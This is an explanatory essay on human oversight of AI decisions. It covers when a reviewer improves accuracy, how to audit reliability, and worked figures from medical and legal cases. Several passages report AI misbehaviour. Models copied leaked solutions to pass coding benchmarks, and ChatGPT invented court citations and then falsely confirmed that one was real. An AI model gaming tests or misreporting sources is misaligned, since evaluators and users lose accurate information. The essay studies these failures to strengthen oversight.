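# Human in the loop: using people to make unreliable AI decisions more reliable

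## What the human-in-the-loop claim says

"Human in the loop" describes an arrangement in which a person's input is a required step in how an AI system learns or decides. Hospitals, banks, public offices and software companies adopt such arrangements because AI systems make mistakes and a person seems well placed to catch them. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), says that people guide the system, correct its errors or make the final decision "to improve the accuracy and reliability of AI". This claim about results can be true of some arrangements and not others.

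### One scan, from training data to signature

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement, uses breast-cancer screening as an example. The AI system flags likely abnormalities on a mammogram, and a radiologist looks at the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend more tests. Much happens before that moment, and in an imagined but ordinary hospital it might go as follows.

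People first enter the loop when radiologists outline the tumours in several thousand old mammograms, years before the patient's scan. Engineers then fit a model to the outlined images and run it on new ones. People enter again when radiologists strike out the model's false marks and add the tumours it missed, and the engineers retrain it on the corrections. Next, the head of the department sets the threshold for how suspicious a patch of tissue must look before the system flags it, which roughly determines how many healthy women will get an alarming letter and how many tumours will be missed. When a 52-year-old woman comes in for her scan, the system flags a spot, and a radiologist compares it with the scan from three years ago, decides on a biopsy and signs the report. At the end of the quarter, the head of the department reviews the figures and may move the threshold or switch the system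 off.

The radiologists supplied training examples when they outlined tumours and gave feedback on outputs when they struck out false marks. The colleague who signed the report made the final judgement. These jobs are easy to confuse because one person may do all of them in the same week. Training examples and feedback change how the system treats later patients but don't help the current one. A final judgement settles the current patient's case, but it doesn't improve the system unless somebody feeds the correction back. People do the same jobs for chatbots. They label the data, score the answers during training and check the finished text, as Axios reported in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025).

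### Valid, reliable, or neither

The glossary's promise of "reliability" covers two separate properties. Validity is how well a system measures or decides what it is supposed to. Reliability, in the narrower sense, is how consistently it performs across repeated runs, similar cases and changed conditions. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy every morning is reliable but not valid. A scale with a worn spring may measure the right thing, with readings that average out to the true weight over a month, but vary by two kilos either side, which is too much for anyone to act on one reading.

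AI systems can fail in both ways. If a hospital sent its sickest patients to one scanner, a model trained on its scans may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the tumour. It will give the same image the same verdict every time, but on the wrong basis. A language model that grades essays may be fair on average but give the same essay a B on Monday and a C on Tuesday.

Official definitions don't always separate consistency from correctness. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, adopts an engineering definition of reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions, and treats reliability as a goal for the overall correctness of a system. By that standard, the scale that is always three kilos out is unreliable. So a supplier who promises "more reliable outcomes" may mean fewer wrong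 answers or more consistent ones, and a buyer should ask which. Adding a person can improve one and worsen the other. Two radiologists often disagree about the same image, so adding radiologists to a perfectly consistent system may reduce its errors but make the hospital's decisions depend more on who is on duty.

### In, on and over the loop

If the radiologist goes home ill and no letters leave the hospital until someone replaces her, she was in the loop. If the letters keep going out, and her absence only means that nobody can stop a bad one, she was on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux make the same distinction. They compare the person in the loop to a gate, without which no decision comes out, and the person on the loop to a switch, which can redirect a process that runs anyway. They point out that a well-known scale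 of automation levels from 2000 moves from one role to the other without marking the change. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. The two screens may look almost identical, but a person who does nothing holds the decision up at level 5 and lets it through at level 6.

By this test, a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if she signs without paying attention. Baum and Laux accept that consequence but deny that such rubber-stamping is oversight. They argue that a well-prepared person on the loop can protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. This counts against the simple rule that Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose in *AI and Human Oversight*, which puts a person in the loop where risks are high or medium and on the loop where they are low. The rule specifies the person's position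 but doesn't ensure that she pays attention.

A person over the loop decides what the system is for, sets its limits and can withdraw it, as the head of the hospital department did, but handles no individual cases. This usage is the least settled. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a "human in command" with ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but their example, a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, is a person in the loop by the test above. Baum and Laux treat setting limits in advance as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" to the whole life of a system, from requirements and design to governance.

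These labels mean little until someone specifies the decision they apply to. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that prompts its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, but for braking she can only adjust the settings beforehand. In lending, too, the decision has to be specified. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a lender's signature on the loan does not show that a person took part in every decision that mattered.

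### Where the phrase came from

The expression is older than the AI systems it now describes. In simulation, a human-in-the-loop model cannot run without a live person. Flight simulators are a familiar example, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has used such simulations to test new procedures with air traffic controllers.

Control engineers used "loop" literally, for a circuit in which a sensor takes a reading, a controller works out a correction, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor reads the result. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-workers, possibly one of the earliest of its kind, that extends this circuit to a human operator who can monitor, steer or reprogram the machine. The prepositions later became important in the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2012 Human Rights Watch distinguished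 weapons that need a person to start an attack (in the loop), weapons whose attack a person can abort (on the loop) and weapons that act with no person involved (out of the loop). Machine-learning researchers meanwhile used "human in the loop" for an annotator who labels examples that a learning system repeatedly selects because its predictions for them are least certain. Baum and Laux observe that the phrase now also covers a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

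The idea that people and machines should share work according to their strengths comes from a 1951 report to the American Air Navigation Development Board. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues listed what people and machines each did better at the time.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
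| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers still cite the list, often without the caution from Fitts and colleagues that they could not foresee what machines people would build. The caution was wise, because they had assigned perceiving patterns to people, and hospitals now buy screening systems to do it.

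They also concluded that people are poor monitors, which counts against quoting them in favour of human review. They held that long stretches of inactivity make people bored and inattentive, and that a person who has not followed the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. They recommended reversing the usual arrangement so that machines check people. They cited the railways, where staff had long kept traffic moving while automatic equipment did most of the watching for collisions. The chairman of the committee that submitted the report said in his foreword that he expected disagreement on this point.

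### The argument in five premises

The person who sees an AI output and may accept, change or reject it is the reviewer. The case for having one can be laid out like this:

1. The AI system makes errors.
2. The reviewer makes errors too, but on different cases.
3. The reviewer notices when the system is wrong.
4. The reviewer has the power and the time to put the answer right.
5. The reviewer does not spoil more right answers than she repairs.

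If all five premises hold, outcomes with the reviewer are at least as good as without her, and they are better if she fixes more answers than she spoils. A radiologist who corrects 30 wrong readings in a year but overturns 40 right ones leaves the hospital with ten more errors than the system would have made alone. If any of the earlier premises fails, the reviewer can fix wrong answers only by luck, but she may still spoil right ones if she is able to change them.

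The first premise is rarely disputed, but the kind of error matters. NIST says a person may be needed for errors that the system can neither detect nor correct by itself.

The second premise can hold even if the reviewer is worse than the system overall. She still helps if her mistakes fall elsewhere and she can tell when to leave an answer alone. Humans therefore don't have to decide better than AI, though Axios noted that talk of humans in the loop assumes they do, "which isn't always true". Knowing when to leave an answer alone is hard, however, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) repeats an irony noted by earlier critics: developers often build a system to outdo human experts, and the same experts then have to supervise it. The reviewer's errors can also become more like the system's over time. Baum and Laux describe an intensive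 care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that she now sees danger as its models represent it. She can still overrule the system, but her judgement is no longer an independent check.

Sterz and colleagues offer a useful way to break down the third and fourth premises. They argue that an overseer needs sufficient knowledge of the situation, the causal power to change it, enough self-control to act, and intentions that fit the role. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, undermines the overseer's knowledge. Causal power fails when the overseer has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office where nobody acts on her objections. Self-control fails, in their example, when the job of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The condition about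 intentions has no counterpart in the list of premises and probably deserves one. A reviewer paid by the case may see an error, have the authority to correct it, and still let it pass so that she can finish more cases.

The fifth premise is the one advocates most often leave unstated. It is an empirical claim, and studies of people and AI working together give mixed results on it. It applies only when people make the final judgement. When they supply examples or feedback, the argument has to assume instead that their answers are right and that the system generalises from them to cases nobody has labelled.

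### The objection that the phrase promises nothing

Wilson and colleagues think the expression "human in the loop" does more harm than good. They cite a typical definition, human input in algorithmic decision-making "at some level", and find it so vague that it is practically meaningless. They call the use of such language to make a product look as good as possible "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

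Their case is partly about the metaphor. A colleague who keeps you "in the loop" gives you information and does not normally expect you to act, whereas an engineer's control loop exists to produce action. Because the phrase can mean either, a company can imply that people have control when it has only given them a dashboard to look at. They also argue that most deployed decision systems contain no loop, because information comes in from many places, a decision goes out, and nothing returns to the start. The rest of their case is about incentives. Some protections in the EU's data-protection law cover only decisions that rest "solely on automated processing", so an organisation can benefit from mentioning a human without giving details. Following the researcher Ben Green, they add that a nominal overseer can help an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid accountability for the harm.

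They accept the word "loop" only for systems that learn from people's corrections, where the process is actually circular. They consider such systems nowhere near deployment in consequential settings. That seems too strong if they mean all systems that learn from human feedback, since developers routinely use human scoring of answers to train chatbots. They are still right that a learning loop is not designed to provide oversight, and a supplier who says "humans in the loop" because contractors labelled the training data has told the customer nothing about who will check a decision.

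The objection is a valid criticism of the bare phrase "human in the loop", but not of the arrangements it describes, some of which may work well under a bad name. The missing return path also matters little, because whether a decision can go out without a person's contribution is a factual question about any process, circular or not. Wilson and colleagues themselves list what they would want to know: whether the human takes part in learning or in deciding, what she can see, when she can intervene, whether her intervention has any effect, and what evidence supports the claimed benefit.

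A definite human-in-the-loop claim names the decision and says who reviews it, what happens if the reviewer does nothing, what she sees and for how long, and what she may change on her own authority. It also needs a comparison, with the AI alone or with the person alone, and a measure, because "better" might mean fewer missed tumours, fewer false alarms or less variation between readers. "A doctor checks every result" specifies almost none of this. A hospital could instead say that a radiologist reads every mammogram the system has passed as clear, before she sees its verdict, with three minutes for each and the authority to recall the patient. It could add that over a year this finds more cancers than the system finds alone, with no more than an agreed number of extra false recalls. Anyone with access to the screening records and later diagnoses could check this.

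## Finding out what is unreliable, and which faults a person can correct

A hospital or bank that wants to put a reviewer behind an AI system should first find out how the system fails, because people can correct some faults and have no real chance against others. An audit for this purpose has six steps:

1. Write down what the output should measure or decide.
2. Check that the developers trained the system to predict that thing, and that the test set measures it.
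3. Run identical cases several times.
4. Vary the wording of the cases and the conditions in which the system works.
5. Compare the system's stated confidence with how often it is right.
6. Compare subgroups, and repeat the test on new data.

Doing the checks in this order saves work, because a system with the wrong target can do very well on the later checks, and errors in an answer key distort every figure an auditor calculates from it.

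### A health score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools like it scored about 200 million people a year.

The extra care was for people with complex health needs, so the tool should have measured illness, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. This was an understandable choice because sick people generally cost more, insurance claims record costs precisely, and the programme was partly meant to save money. But Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers, such as transport and work,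 and to distrust and discrimination in health care as possible reasons. Because the tool predicted cost, it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, although it did not use race as an input. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were at or above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

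Comparing the tool's predictions with actual costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

Doctors already reviewed patients as part of this process, but the review left most of the bias in place. When a patient scored above the 55th percentile, her doctor received background information about her and considered whether she should enrol. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have produced 26.9%. These simulated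 comparisons leave out administrative and human factors that also affected enrolment, so they can't show how much of the shortfall came from the doctors' judgement.

Changing what the model predicted did much more to reduce the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and the researchers then tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and Obermeyer and colleagues report that the new version reduced this difference by 84%. A more powerful model of cost would not have helped, because it would have reproduced the gap in spending more closely.

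### Test sets with faults of their own

Buyers of language models rarely know what target the developers used in training, so they rely on benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers assessed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability it is meant to measure. One well-known benchmark, for example, uses school word problems to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning" and counts an answer as right only if it matches the key exactly.

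Most of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More than a quarter relied at least partly on material chosen because it was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with exam questions written for students without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. The review's percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

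Two audits by OpenAI show in more detail what can go wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of a problem, and it passes if its change satisfies tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

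That percentage applies only to the hardest tasks, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tests may have caused a large part of the remaining failures. Leaked answers, however, raised scores. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. Because the two problems affect scores in opposite directions, nobody can recover the true figure with a simple correction.

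OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter had let through. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable, a narrower category than "broken".

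The best model nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the set. It may have done so because some tests accept incomplete fixes, or because it copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

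An organisation should therefore build a test set from its own recent cases and have people who know the work check the answer key. The key may still contain errors, as it did in SWE-bench Verified, even though three experts had independently reviewed every task before the benchmark's release.

### Running the same case again

Suppose two systems each average 80% correct answers over five runs. The steady one answers the same 80% of questions correctly every time. The erratic one has an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly in each run, so its chance of getting a given question right all five times is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

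| Over five runs | Steady system | Erratic system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Questions right every time | 80% | 33% |
| Questions wrong every time | 20% | 0.03% |
| Questions sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 0% | 67% |
| Questions right by majority vote | 80% | 94% |

A benchmark that reports only an average cannot distinguish these systems, but they need different remedies. A majority vote over five runs corrects most of the erratic system's errors without human help, raising its accuracy to 94%. Rerunning the steady system does not correct its errors. If they occur mainly in recognisable kinds of cases, such as scanned documents or questions about tax, the organisation can send only those cases to a person. Real systems fall between these two extremes, and a vote helps less when the runs tend to make the same mistake.

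*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this property in AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with tools. Each task's score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over several runs, and the overall score is the average across tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady system would score 1, and the erratic one would score 0.36 over very many runs. Over only five runs, the erratic system would score about 0.49 on average, because so few runs make a system look more consistent than it is.

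The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The agents ran each task five times, using 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service requests from τ-bench. Consistency was low for every model, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Over 24 months of releases, a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis, and other software around the same models might have produced different results. But the finding is recent and covers three large developers, so a buyer shouldn't assume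 that a more accurate model is also more consistent.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. For GPT-5, according to figures relayed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, the horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore meant giving the model tasks less than a fifth as long. The horizons for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, so between the two models the 50% horizon grew by about half and the 80% horizon by a quarter.

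This gap does not measure consistency directly, since the steady and the erratic system would both meet an 80% standard. The shorter horizon is also hard to estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A small change in ability can therefore move an 80% horizon in that range a long way. Still, the estimates have some stability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error.

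Time horizons have grown much longer since GPT-5, but mainly on work that a computer can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's November 2026 update found continued exponential progress in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His evidence covers a few months at one company, so it is a reason to test AI on real work but does not show how fast AI is progressing everywhere.

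### Changing the wording and the conditions

A customer may write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", and a robust system treats the two alike. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five rewordings of each task. They also made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the names and formats of the data that the agents received. Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, though an engineer might expect the opposite. The effect varied widely between models, and the latest ones were only modestly better. A test with only one phrasing per case will therefore make some systems look more reliable than they are.

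The robustness score is accuracy after a change, such as rewording the questions, divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. An auditor should also check individual cases, because a system can score a perfect 1 and still give some customers wrong answers to questions it previously answered correctly. For example, if it answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly in each of two wordings, it scores 1 even if 20 answers went from right to wrong and another 20 from wrong to right.

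### Comparing confidence with results

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. An auditor checks it by grouping the answers by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, so the average gap is 10 points. The system is overconfident in the 90% group, whose answers a reviewer is most likely to trust.

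To find the errors, a reviewer needs confidence scores with good discrimination, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A system that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the reviewer choose which answers to check. Both properties matter when an organisation uses a confidence threshold to decide which cases go to a person.

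Newer models have improved more in calibration than in discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task and found noticeably better calibration in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A supplier may therefore be right that its model is "well calibrated" even if the model's confidence ratings are of little use for choosing which outputs to review.

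Errors in the answer key also make a system look overconfident, because confident, correct answers are marked wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Almost every agent was better calibrated on those 26 tasks than on the full set.

### Comparing subgroups and new data

A system can work well on average but badly for one group. The auditor should choose the groups beforehand and compare them on what matters, which in the health case was illness, not cost. If a system is right in 80% of 400 cases, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, but in a subgroup of 25 cases it is about 16. A subgroup result of 70% might then be bad luck, and 85% would be weak evidence that the system works well for that group. The auditor should collect more cases from a small group before deciding.

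New data means cases that the developers could not have used in training, preferably from the place where the system will be used. It protects against the leaked answers that OpenAI found and against changes in the world since training. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the test over time, because performance can decline without anyone noticing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can also change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge who scores them. If two systems swap places when the auditor draws a different sample, she has no good reason to prefer either.

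### Which faults a reviewer can correct

An organisation that has listed the faults still has to work out where to put people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or stops a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone retrains or redesigns the system after looking at many outputs. It adds that error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available intervention works. On that basis, faults fall into four groups.

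| Fault | Example | What corrects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible slip | A refund larger than the price on the screen | Any attentive reviewer, or an automatic check |
| Error only an expert sees | A code change that passes its tests but solves half the problem | A reviewer with the skill and time to work through it |
| Error that needs missing information | A citation to a court decision that does not exist | Access to the database or record that settles the question |
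| Wrong target | A health score that predicts cost | Redesign of the system |

Visible mistakes are still common. In the customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent violation for all models, although the newest models broke the rules much less often overall. When a rule can detect the mistake, such as a refund above the purchase price, checking with software will usually be cheaper and more dependable than using a person.

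Expertise improves detection but doesn't guarantee it. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers found that tests accepting incomplete fixes were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while AI agents and a researcher found this in 4.1%. OpenAI concluded that the agents had found the same broad problems but undercounted them. Each engineer had the reference solution and four colleagues judging the same task, which few reviewers can count on in daily work.

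Whether a reviewer catches an invented citation depends largely on what they can look up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The decisions had plausible names and reference numbers, so reading the brief more carefully would not have shown that they were fake. One of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. A trainee could have exposed the problem in minutes by searching a legal database. Courts in several countries have since dealt with similar filings. The number of such filings is a poor guide to whether newer models invent fewer citations, because it also depends on how many lawyers use the models and how many opponents check. A law firm can measure how often a model invents citations by looking up every citation in a sample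 of drafts.

Looking up a citation in a database does not catch every error, because the citation may lead to a real decision that does not support the argument. To catch that error, the reviewer needs legal skill as well as access to the database. The same output can contain both invented citations and real ones that do not support the argument, so an organisation should classify the individual faults it has found rather than whole systems.

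Someone who reviews one case at a time cannot correct a model that was trained to predict the wrong thing. Each score from the health tool was a reasonable forecast of that patient's costs, and nothing on a doctor's screen would have marked it as an error. Adding a second doctor to each decision would have increased a hospital's spending without correcting the fault. A comparison of thousands of patients revealed the problem, and the remedy was to train the tool on a different label. New labels can contain errors too, particularly when people supply them by hand.

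A reviewer who sees only one answer also cannot tell whether another run would have given a different one. The organisation can run each case several times and show her where the answers disagree. With the erratic system from the earlier example, five runs would disagree on about two-thirds of the questions, and a majority vote would answer most of those correctly without her. With the steady system, the runs would always agree, so she would get no warnings even though one answer in five would be wrong.

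## Working out whether adding a person reduces errors

Even a reviewer who can recognise an AI system's errors may spoil more answers than she fixes. An organisation can calculate whether she reduces errors from the AI's accuracy without her, the share of its wrong answers she corrects, and the share of its right answers she spoils.

### The break-even point

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right by itself. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer replaces with right ones. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of right AI outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

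A final answer can be right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the reviewer did not spoil its answer, which happens in *a*(1 − *f*) of all cases, or the AI was wrong and she corrected it, which happens in (1 − *a*)*d*. Adding the two gives:

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Without her, accuracy would be *a*, so the difference she makes is (1 − *a*)*d* − *af*, the errors she corrects minus the right answers she spoils. This is positive when:

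*a* < *d* / (*d* + *f*)

The right-hand side is the break-even point. If the AI is more accurate than that, the reviewer adds more errors than she removes. Suppose she corrects half of the wrong answers (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly changes 3% of the right ones (*f* = 0.03). Her break-even point is 0.5 / 0.53, or about 94.3%. The results for every 1,000 cases are as follows.

| AI alone | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | AI with the reviewer |
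| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 100 | 24 | 87.6% |
| 90% | 50 | 27 | 92.3% |
| 94.3% | 28 | 28 | 94.3% |
| 98% | 10 | 29 | 96.1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. She lowers accuracy in the last row because the AI makes only 20 errors for her to correct, and she can wrongly change any of its 980 correct answers. The organisation may not notice, because its final results can still improve. If a supplier upgrades its system from 90% to 98% accuracy, the final results rise from 92.3% to 96.1%, although the new system would have reached 98% without the reviewer.

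Even if the reviewer caught all 20 errors, she would still spoil 29 right answers and leave slightly more errors than before. If the system is 98% accurate and she catches half its mistakes, she reduces errors only if she overrides fewer than about 1% of its right answers. So when a system is very accurate, training a reviewer to leave right answers alone can matter more than training her to find wrong ones.

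The calculation treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but they probably change when the system improves. A better system may make subtler errors, and people tend to look less carefully when errors are rare. But a reviewer who trusts the new system more may overrule it less. An organisation should measure both rates again after an upgrade.

The comparison should also account for how much harm each error does, since the formula counts all errors equally. When the AI is 98% accurate, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and spoils 29 right answers. If the 10 were missed tumours and the 29 became unnecessary recalls, she would still be worth having, provided a missed tumour were at least three times as bad as an unnecessary recall. If the 29 included many tumours that the AI had found, this argument for using her would fail.

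### The sum with real doctors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to fill in the formula. They recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries and gave each 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with the guideline or textbook passages it had drawn on, and could change their own answer.

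Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of the physicians improved and one got worse. These gains look less like a clear success for people and AI working together when compared with how well CORA did alone.

The published counts are enough to calculate CORA's accuracy. In 171 decisions the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, and in 48 the reverse was true. The physicians' first answers were wrong in 215 decisions, so both were wrong in the remaining 44. CORA was therefore wrong in 48 + 44 = 92 decisions and right in 644, an accuracy of 87.5%. On its own, it would have been about five percentage points more accurate than the assisted physicians.

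Physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases CORA got wrong, a catch rate of 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases it got right, a false-override rate of 10%. In most of those 67, the physician started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one. At these rates, the break-even point is a system accuracy of about 76%, so the physicians would have improved a system that was right 70% of the time but not CORA. They also switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 17 times, and in 15 of those cases they had judged that a citation supported the wrong answer.

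The catch rate is based on only 92 wrong answers, and the physicians could not consult a colleague or look anything up. Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered without AI, so a second look may explain part of the gain.

This trial found augmentation, meaning that the person with AI did better than the person alone. It did not find synergy, which would require the person with AI to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A hospital that will keep its doctors regardless needs to know whether there is augmentation, but one deciding whether to add a doctor to a system that could run by itself needs the comparison with AI alone.

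### Errors that people and AI share

A reviewer will rarely correct an error she would have made herself, which limits the catch rate. If an AI system is right 90% of the time and a person is right 80% of the time, the highest accuracy they could reach together depends on how many errors they share, as in these two versions of 100 cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
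| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Best possible combination | 98% | 92% |

Suppose an AI is wrong in ten of 100 cases and a person is wrong in twenty. If their errors are independent, the person is wrong on a fifth of the AI's ten errors, so both are wrong in two cases. Someone who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would be right 98% of the time. If both are wrong in eight cases, that figure falls to 92%.

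The shared errors also mean that a few wrong overrides would cancel out her corrections. She has the right answer in only two of the ten cases the AI gets wrong, so her catch rate cannot exceed 20% unless she works out something new. In another 12 cases, the AI is right and her own answer would be wrong. Even if she corrects both errors, she has to accept the AI's answer in at least ten of those 12 cases to avoid adding errors overall.

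The AI's accuracy is the same in both columns, and so is the person's, so an organisation that knows only these two figures can't tell which column it is in. It has to test the person and the AI on the same cases and count how often both fail.

In the dermatology trial, the physician and the AI were both wrong in 6.0% of decisions, compared with 3.7% if their errors had been independent. Some overlap is expected because some questions are hard for everyone. The extra overlap lowered the highest accuracy physicians could reach by choosing between the two answers from 96.3% to 94.0%. They reached 82.6%, so most of their errors came from choosing the wrong answer when the other was right. They did not correct any of the 44 shared errors.

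Physicians and AI can also reach the same wrong answer independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran an AI assistant during every consultation but showed its suggestions to the physician in only some of them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who had not seen it gave the same diagnosis 38.8% of the time. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases, which probably increased the overlap. Physicians who had seen the wrong suggestion gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, but the study was small and the difference could be due to chance.

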